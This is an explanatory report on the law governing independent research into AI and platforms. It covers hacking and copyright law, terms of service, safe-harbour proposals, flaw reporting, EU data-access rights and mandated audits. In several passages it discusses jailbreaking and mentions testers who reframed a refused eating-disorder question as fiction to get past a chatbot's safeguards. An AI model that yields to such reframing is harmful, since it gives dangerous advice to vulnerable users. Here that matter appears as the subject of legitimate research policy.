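The victory was narrow. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Bates dismissed the suit as moot and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects this kind of research. His ruling does not bind other courts, and the law firm Proskauer stressed that companies can still sue under other laws over violations of their terms of service.

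The Supreme Court ruled on the same law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. The court held that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. According to the ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, the decision makes clear that breaking terms of service is not enough to make someone liable under the Act. That goes somewhat further than the judgment, which left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

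*Van Buren* seems to favour researchers who test chatbots. Someone with a valid account who gets a model to give a forbidden answer is misusing a service that she is entitled to use. If her prompt retrieves another customer's files, she has accessed data that she was never entitled to see. No court has settled at what point between these two cases an attack on a model's safeguards becomes hacking, and companies have an interest in a broad definition. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and presented copies of its articles that it had obtained from ChatGPT, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had hacked the product.

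A direct warning from the company can make continued access illegal. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Amazon relied on that precedent against Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on Amazon through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop, citing Amazon's warning letter and the private user data that the browser sent to Perplexity's servers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

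The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August 2026. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court found that Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

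The case was about shopping, but browser extensions for research work in much the same way. The extension that reordered people's feeds on X ran in volunteers' own accounts and sent what the volunteers saw to the researchers' server. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the volunteers, not the researchers, were accessing X. This argument does not help researchers who log in to their own accounts after a warning letter. The ruling is also preliminary, binds only courts in the western states, and concerns only hacking law. In *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026), The Fashion Law expects companies to rely more on their terms of service.

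### Copyright law and technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and it may apply even if they copy nothing. A model's software is a copyrighted work, so a company could argue that a filter controls access to it and that a prompt designed to get past the filter is illegal. Wilful bypassing for commercial gain is also a crime.

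Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, grants exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already have one. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another that would let researchers bypass the safeguards of generative AI systems to test them for bias, and supporters wanted it to cover other kinds of harmful output too. The Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, and the Librarian refused it. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not remove.

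The decision left open whether jailbreaking (using prompts to get past a model's safeguards) violates section 1201, so researchers have no guarantee that it doesn't. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Privacy and the NYU Ad Observatory

Companies can also object that research exposes other people's data, though the best-known dispute over this never reached a court. The United States has no general privacy statute, so researchers there mostly have to consider state laws, including rules on recording conversations without everyone's consent.

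New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install an extension that copied the political adverts they saw on Facebook and information about how those adverts were targeted. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its data tools. Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that a privacy settlement with the FTC required it to act. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose names Facebook showed to everyone who saw the adverts. The FTC publicly rejected Facebook's claim about the settlement, saying that the agreement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

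The episode set no legal precedent. Facebook had stopped much of the team's work by disabling a few accounts, and the FTC's letter did not restore them. Privacy is still a serious objection to some studies of donated conversations, but in this case Facebook judged the objection itself and benefited from upholding it.

### European differences

In the European Union, the GDPR applies to researchers as well as companies. A researcher who collects posts or conversations that identify people needs a legal basis, although the law relaxes several duties for scientific research. EU law also protects some databases that American copyright law does not.

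Researchers have stronger defences in the European Union. Under a 2019 copyright directive, universities and other research organisations can copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it, and companies cannot remove that right by contract. Campaign groups and newspapers do not usually qualify. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish illegal access to a computer only where someone breaches a security measure, and under its preamble, breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data.

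### What the AI companies' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accept automated queries through their APIs but have stricter rules for their chat interfaces. The companies revise these rules often, and this comparison uses the versions in force in 2025.

OpenAI's terms barred users from using programs to extract ChatGPT's output and from bypassing its safety measures. They also required accurate registration details, so an account for an invented 13-year-old would breach them. Anthropic allowed automated access only with an API key or its explicit permission, and prohibited jailbreaking without prior authorisation. Google told users to follow the instructions on its web pages about where automated programs may go. It banned bypassing its safety filters, but said it might make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes. xAI allowed only members of an official red team (people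 who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and others with its approval to bypass its safeguards.

Researchers who study Grok's public posts also have to consider X's terms of service. Since November 2024, these have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond the limit of a million a day. This clause could spare X from having to prove its losses, the weak point of its case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

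None of the four had a general ban on publishing test results, and OpenAI said that it welcomed research papers about its API. The restrictions mostly concern security flaws. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which tells researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company. The policy says, "We ask only to coordinate on the timing of such disclosures". This condition is common in software security, but it suits a flaw that criminals could quickly exploit much better than a finding that a chatbot gives teenagers poor advice, which parents would want to know immediately.

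The terms leave it unclear whether many safety tests are allowed. Asking ChatGPT about eating disorders is ordinary use, but presenting the same question as fiction after a refusal, as the testers did in October 2026, could count as bypassing a safety measure, and the company decides whether it does.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies replace this discretion with two public promises. Both would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and dangerous advice as well as security flaws.

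The proposed legal protection is a promise not to sue. The company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. As a technical protection, the company would also promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. This includes an independently reviewed application process, a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and reinstatement of researchers banned by mistake.

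In return, researchers would follow rules of engagement borrowed from software security. They would test only the systems covered, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research but claimed "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a researcher who embarrassed either company could not count on protection.

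A company cannot waive criminal law, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime even when done for testing. Only governments can protect researchers from prosecution for this, so the paper also recommends that they issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create a safe harbour in statute.

### Impostors who claim to be researchers

One objection to legal protections for uninvited research is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could say he was testing whether the model would provide them.

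Longpre and colleagues propose a convincing legal protection, adapted from an earlier proposal for social media research. It would depend on what people did rather than who they say they are, and they would have to justify their conduct afterwards. Someone who used or sold instructions obtained from a model would not qualify and could still be sued or prosecuted. The current rules also deter university researchers more than criminals, because university lawyers care more about terms of service.

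The technical half is harder to defend, because a lawsuit does not undo the harm if an impostor has already obtained something dangerous. Reviewing suspensions only afterwards avoids giving anyone an exemption in advance, but reviewers would find it difficult to tell researchers from impostors. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts a week, 20 of which belong to researchers, and every owner appeals, claiming to be a researcher. A reviewer who recognised all the real researchers and rejected 99% of the impostors would still reinstate about 100 impostors.

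Approval in advance works better for the riskiest tests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, government bodies or non-profits vet researchers and give them API keys, so that the company could trace any misuse to the organisation responsible. The University of Michigan handles access to some of Meta's data in a similar way. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose only a few friendly partners and exclude its critics. An API key also doesn't help someone who needs to test the chat interface from an account that looks like an ordinary teenager's.

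### Who has adopted any of it

OpenAI was the first to respond to the proposal. After reading a draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company that runs bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) for other firms, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Firms that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if third parties sue them. The safe harbour is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal and covers unexpected or unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws. But adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes. Other corporate promises are narrower.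 IBM (2025), for example, protects only the investigation of a "security flaw or vulnerability".

Governments have done less. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Testing whether a chatbot discriminates, for instance, may not count as looking for a security flaw. The policy also does not affect private lawsuits.

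Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state measures on frontier AI, including the laws passed in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None makes researchers liable for anything, but none has a safe harbour for security researchers who use a frontier model in their work. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, infers that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will have one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests. Connecticut's law comes closest to protecting researchers because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes tests that the system's owner has approved, but this helps hired testers more than uninvited ones.

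### Reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. Software security has developed a routine for this over decades. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker has a set time to repair it, a coordinating body can alert other affected firms, and a public catalogue gives the flaw a number that everyone can use to refer to it.

AI has systems for reporting flaws but no established routine for using them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these systems, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously, which matters to someone who fears a ban. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit that works on security, has 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic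 had reporting channels.

Reporting AI flaws differs from reporting software bugs, partly because of the technology. A prompt that defeats one model may also defeat competitors' models, whereas a conventional bug often affects only one product. The finder currently has to tell each company separately. The developer also needs to know the model, its version, the country and whether the user reached it through an app or an API, yet most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Google's bug bounty accepts some prompt-based attacks but sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A researcher who found that a chatbot omits the suicide hotline could easily try several forms before finding one that fits.

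Reporting a flaw can be legally risky when it produces child sexual abuse material, because possessing or sending the evidence is a crime. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, tries to solve the duplication with a single form. The questions vary with the type of flaw, and the resulting machine-readable report can be sent to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to topics, so that Meta would receive every report about Llama 3.3. It recommends combining this with a safe harbour for people who report flaws. A shared form makes flaws easier to report, but it cannot stop a company from closing the account a researcher used to find them.

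## Researchers' legal right to data in the European Union

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to data, so a company that refuses may be breaking the law. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts, and paragraph 4 covers data that only the company holds.

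These duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which must reach an average of at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The research must help detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU. The DSA lists kinds of systemic risk but does not define the term. The list in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) includes the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and people's mental well-being. A study of whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice about self-harm would easily fit.

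### Data that anyone can see

Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for the data they need for their research. The company must then give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

This right has applied since 2023. Researchers needed it because companies were closing the routes to data they had used before. X, then called Twitter, withdrew its free research API that year, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

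Companies have applied the rule very differently. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project that monitors access, asks applicants to report how companies handled their applications. According to WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, TikTok had approved 11 of the 13 applications that the project tracked, while X had rejected 11 of 23. These are small numbers from applicants who chose to report. Most companies decide within a month or two, but some have taken more than 200 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition*.

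Platforms can restrict what approved researchers do with the data. YouTube forbids them to use it to draw conclusions about the platform's usage or revenue, and X forbids them to monitor "sensitive events", which could rule out a study of false claims after a terrorist attack. Researchers have also found gaps and errors in the data they received by comparing it with posts they had scraped themselves, so scraping is useful even to people with official access. YouTube permits approved researchers to scrape, which Democracy Reporting International (2025) cites as evidence that other platforms could be less restrictive.

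### The €120 million fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failing to give researchers access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision in detail.

For the first five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees assessed applications, all part-time. X sometimes left applicants waiting more than a month for a reply, but demanded answers from them within two weeks.

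X defended its refusals with a narrow reading of the law. It rejected researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. It also argued that research had to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU, and had to concern X's design rather than how people misused the platform. An American studying foreign interference in elections around the world, including European ones, would have met none of these conditions.

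The Commission rejected these arguments. Under paragraph 12, researchers don't have to live in the EU or belong to an institution, and a study can include other countries if that helps to explain a risk in Europe. X also could not send rejected applicants to its paid API, because the cost unlawfully restricted research. The Commission found X in breach for limiting how much data researchers could collect, but not for how long their access lasted.

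The ruling on scraping may matter most to people who audit AI systems. The Commission held that a contract term contradicts paragraph 12 if it forbids eligible researchers to collect public data themselves, and it told X to change its terms. Researchers do not need X's permission first, but X can still block a scraper it doesn't recognise, and the researcher then has to show that she qualifies. The ruling gives European researchers an argument that the defendants in X's American scraping lawsuits did not have. However, the decision binds only X, and the EU's courts can overturn the Commission's interpretation.

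Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026 and called it the EU's "full secret censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling reply that the Commission has to publish a version of it anyway, and that the data in dispute are already public. X had offered researchers the same data that it sells to anyone for $5,000 a month or more. Marsh works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Seiling coordinates the Collaboratory, so both have an interest in wider access, but their reply is sound. The data-access part of the decision does not require X to remove any posts. Critics may fear that researchers will use the data to argue for more removals, but that is an objection to what researchers might say, not to their access to public posts.

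Under pressure from the Commission, AliExpress made binding commitments on researchers' access to public data in June 2025. In October, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to provide such access.

### Data that only the company holds

Paragraph 4 covers data that researchers cannot collect by scraping. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives moderation records and exposure logs as examples; the logs record what the service showed its users. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in a delegated act, which took effect on 29 October 2025.

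A researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises the Digital Services Act (DSA) in each EU country. She can apply to the coordinator where her institution is based or the one where the company has its EU base, but the coordinator in the company's country makes the decision. For most of the largest platforms, that coordinator is Ireland's media regulator.

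*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for access. Goanta and Iamnitchi, one of the first teams to apply, failed five of them. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes their request for TikTok data on how paid political content spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators.

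| What the applicant must show | What the regulator found lacking in Goanta and Iamnitchi's application |
|---|---|
| Membership of a research organisation | Valid proof |
| Independence from commercial interests | Enough detail |
| Where the funding comes from | Nothing |
| Adequate security, confidentiality and data protection | Sufficient proof |
| That the data and the period covered are necessary and proportionate | Sufficient justification |
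| That the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | Nothing |
| A commitment to publish the results free of charge | An explanation of what they would publish, given data protection |

The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, but can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request, a formal demand that specifies the data and how the researcher will access them. Irish law then obliges the company to comply, under the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009*.

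The company can ask the coordinator to amend the request. If the company says it does not have the data, the coordinator should be able to check whether the data don't exist or whether, for example, encryption prevents the company from reading them. If the company objects on commercial grounds, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency advises coordinators to consider a more secure form of access before they consider refusal. The company can also propose mediation, but the coordinator doesn't have to take part and makes the final decision on any amendment.

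Some data can go straight to the researcher. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where the researcher can analyse the records but not take them away. The company or an outside firm may run it. The company should not restrict which analysis software the researcher uses, or set its own rules for deleting data, unless the coordinator has included those conditions in the request.

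### The first requests

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said that nobody had obtained data yet but that regulators were getting closer to granting access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

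Four months later, on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that coordinators questioned applicants over several rounds and had still not approved any application for non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on the talk.

AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests for vetted access, to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. It asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary (AlgorithmWatch, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*). If Weller is right, the group was still waiting for an answer. However, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), published earlier that month, says AlgorithmWatch is already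 using vetted access for the study.

Applying takes a lot of work. Goanta and Iamnitchi both had full-time university posts, but could not prove it to the regulator because their documents were not in one of its official languages. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the decision, but Irish law applied, and the coordinator's assessment was a non-binding opinion. They received the refusal on 19 February 2026, nearly four months after applying.

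Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which few researchers can easily arrange. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. Small institutions will find this hardest, so access may depend more on administrative support than on the importance of the research question. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept a heavy burden of proof because the data are so sensitive. They also say they applied too early, before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should do better.

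### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to 31 March, three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has four months from the notification to comply, so the duties begin in January 2027. They include giving researchers access to data, assessing systemic risks, undergoing yearly independent audits and publishing a database of adverts.

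The DSA has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT has been able to search the web for years. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), the legal doubt was whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links still counts as a search engine. The European Commission decided that it does. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web.

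It is still unclear whether OpenAI's new duties cover the whole of ChatGPT. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that they cover information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI has to assess along with those of search. The Commission says it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which does not settle the question.

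The narrow reading would exclude much of what earlier audits examined. For example, when a teenager confides in ChatGPT about self-harm, it may answer without searching the web. But answering with web search and answering without it are hard to separate completely, because the model's training affects both. Evidence about one will therefore often be informative about the other.

### Conversations, model changes and safety tests

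Vermeulen and Lemoine expect paragraph 12 to give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This may not be much, since ChatGPT writes most of its answers for one person at a time. If an answer that any visitor could obtain by asking counts as publicly accessible, the Commission's reasoning about X suggests that OpenAI could not use its terms to stop eligible researchers from collecting answers automatically. Otherwise, paragraph 12 would not help researchers who use programs to test the chat interface.

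Conversation records are not public, so researchers would have to request them under paragraph 4. They resemble the exposure logs that Ohme and Seiling mention, because both record what the service gave its users. The main obstacles are likely to be privacy and the dispute over whether the law covers chats without a search.

Researchers also want to know when a model changed and what effect the change had. Companies should provide documentation, including changelogs, with the data they release, but a dataset's changelog may not record a new version of the model. A researcher could ask which version of the model produced each answer, or ask for the results of the company's own A/B tests, in which it gives different versions of a product to different users. According to Bruns's notes, researchers pressing for access asked for such tests.

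Researchers have a reasonable claim to safety test results because paragraph 4 also covers research into whether a company's measures against systemic risks work. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data researchers can request, including data related to the risks and measures in their own risk assessments. Suppose OpenAI told the Commission that its safeguards protect minors and cited its score of 0.987 on self-harm as evidence. A researcher could then argue that she needs the test conversations and their grades to judge that claim.

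OpenAI might reply that these are not "data". Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. Annabell (2026) finds in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platform companies interpret it narrowly, as anonymised, aggregated figures in datasets the companies have defined in advance. On that interpretation, a researcher might receive the 0.987 again but not the answers behind it. The catalogues will not resolve this question, because they don't limit what researchers can request, and Weller described those published so far as highly superficial.

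### One request, step by step

Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know how often ChatGPT gives a crisis hotline to teenagers in the EU who mention suicide. Test accounts cannot show how often real teenagers get one, so she needs non-public data.

She asks for a random sample of 2,000 conversations from January and February 2027, all from accounts that OpenAI classifies as under-18 and all flagged by OpenAI's filters for suicide or self-harm. For each one, she wants the text without names, the country, the model version, and whether ChatGPT searched the web. She also asks for the total number of flagged conversations so that she can estimate the number of failures across the EU. If 300 of the 2,000 conversations should have included a hotline and didn't, the failure rate among flagged conversations is 15%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points.

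The researcher would have more trouble studying the conversations that the filters missed. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations mentions suicide, she would need about 100,000 of them to find 100 missed cases. The other 99,900 would be teenagers' conversations about homework, friends and other topics, and the regulator could well call her request disproportionate. She could instead propose that a program search the conversations inside a secure environment and show her only the likely matches.

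She applies on 1 March 2027, through the Dutch coordinator or directly to the Irish one, which supervises ChatGPT. She includes proof of her post in a language that the Irish regulator accepts, details of her funding, a data protection assessment and a plan for publishing only totals and short, disguised examples. The 80 working days end on 21 June, not allowing for public holidays. If the regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a reasoned request and publishes an overview on the portal.

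OpenAI might then reply that it has already deleted some of the conversations, which the regulator can check. It might also say that the records would reveal how its filters work, which is a reason to provide them in a secure environment. It could also argue that chats without a web search are outside the designation. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* suggests that a company which thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits. The researcher could list the conversations with a web search separately in her request, so that a dispute about the others need not delay them.

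Even if the researcher gets all the data she asked for, it will leave out teenagers who registered as adults unless OpenAI has identified them. She also won't know whether anyone called the hotline.

### Privacy and confidentiality

Her request would let a stranger read some of the most private things teenagers write. Unlike people who donate their data to a study, these teenagers would not have agreed to take part. When the Commission was drafting the detailed rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. That is a good reply for public posts, but it is weaker for private conversations with a chatbot.

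A secure environment is a better answer because the records never leave it. It also weakens the trade-secret objection, since competitors would see only the published results. But it makes the research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that a contract may prevent a team from sharing its data with others, including peer reviewers. Readers would then have to take the psychologist's figure of 15% on trust, although she would have no product to sell and a second team could apply for the same records.

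### Chatbots outside the rules, and the British plan

The August designation covers no other stand-alone chatbot. Researchers therefore have no equivalent right to data from Anthropic's Claude, Google's separate Gemini app or Character.AI. The threshold is based on the number of users, so a companion chatbot with 5 million vulnerable users can stay below it however much harm it does.

The Commission has said that the DSA can cover large AI models built into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The article quotes a Commission source who contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which is built into X. Researchers can therefore make a case for data about Grok's posts on X or Google's AI Overviews. Data about Grok's own website and app is much harder to get under the DSA.

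The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a framework giving researchers access to data for studying online safety, but the government has not yet used this power. In September 2026 an expert taskforce recommended how to proceed (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, describes three routes that should develop side by side. Regulators would clarify the rules on scraping, and a statutory safe harbour might follow. Companies would make it easier for users to donate their data, eventually through a continuous feed instead of occasional downloads. An independent body with legal powers would obtain data that scraping and donation cannot provide.

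That body could spare researchers from negotiating with each company, though the government still has to decide how to fund and run it. The taskforce also studied social media, so its plan might not help people who audit chatbots. In the meantime, British researchers can use the European procedure. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that the DSA requires the risk to be in the EU, but not the researcher. A university in Leeds could therefore apply to the Irish regulator for ChatGPT data about teenagers in France, but not about teenagers in Leeds alone.

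## Audits and inspections required by law

A researcher who applies for data under the DSA sees only the data she requested and the regulator approved. Lawmakers can go further and require a company to let someone examine its systems or records. What the examiner finds depends largely on who chooses the examiner, who pays and who sets the limits of the examination.

### New York City's hiring tools

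Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the auditor cannot work for the employer, have a financial interest in the tool, or have helped to build, distribute or use it. In Cen and Alur's terms, this auditor is external but not a third party, because the employer hires and pays the auditor.

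The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* gives the example of a tool that screens CVs. The tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 47/48, or 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race or ethnicity, and for each combination of race and sex.

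Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 52.2% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more Native American woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still include that group's number of applicants and its selection rate.

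Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. In the city's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might break other discrimination laws.

Employers also have some choice over the audit data. In the CV example, the tool's vendor supplies records from several employers, so the audit describes how the tool performed across all of them rather than how one employer uses it.

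### Why a missing report proves nothing

Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these summaries, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Nobody can tell from an employer's website whether it has no such tool, has one it considers exempt, or has an audit it would prefer not to show. The study's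 term for this is "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Another employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down.

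Employers have a financial reason not to publish bad ratios. The study puts the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case worth much more. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of the tools in general use, though the study cannot show by how much.

The city has not made up for this with enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city department's first two years of work. The department relies on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had also checked 32 companies'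 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. The department has accepted most of the recommendations and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Even with a working helpline, complaints would be a poor way to find biased hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Raji and colleagues also cite research showing that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report street problems to 311. If they are also less likely to complain about employers, the department will receive fewer complaints from some of the people the law is meant to protect.

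### Yearly audits under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA avoids the first of New York's problems because the European Commission decides which services are "very large", so a company cannot quietly exempt itself. Companies with designated services must publish their audit reports, although they may redact confidential material. Zornetta (2026) presents these audits as an answer to an old complaint that outsiders could not verify platforms' transparency reports.

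The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result, limits audits of the same company to ten consecutive years, and bans the auditor from selling the company related services in the year before and the year after the audit. Britain gives the regulator more control. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) compares the DSA's audits with the "skilled person's reports" that the British regulator Ofcom can demand when it investigates an online service. Ofcom appoints or approves the expert, and the company pays.

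DSA auditors are entitled to far more data than any outside researcher. Companies must give them all relevant data, including data about algorithms. The accountancy firm EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on the audit. But when the first 19 companies published their audit reports in late 2024, critics found that the auditors had made little use of this access.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out legal interpretation. EY used the wording of the law as its standard, adding Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta had defined as within 72 hours, and to suspend people who "frequently" post illegal content, which Meta took to mean at least seven violations in a year.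 Publishing these definitions was useful because outsiders had not known them. But an auditor who accepts them is only checking that Meta follows its own definitions, without testing whether they satisfy the law.

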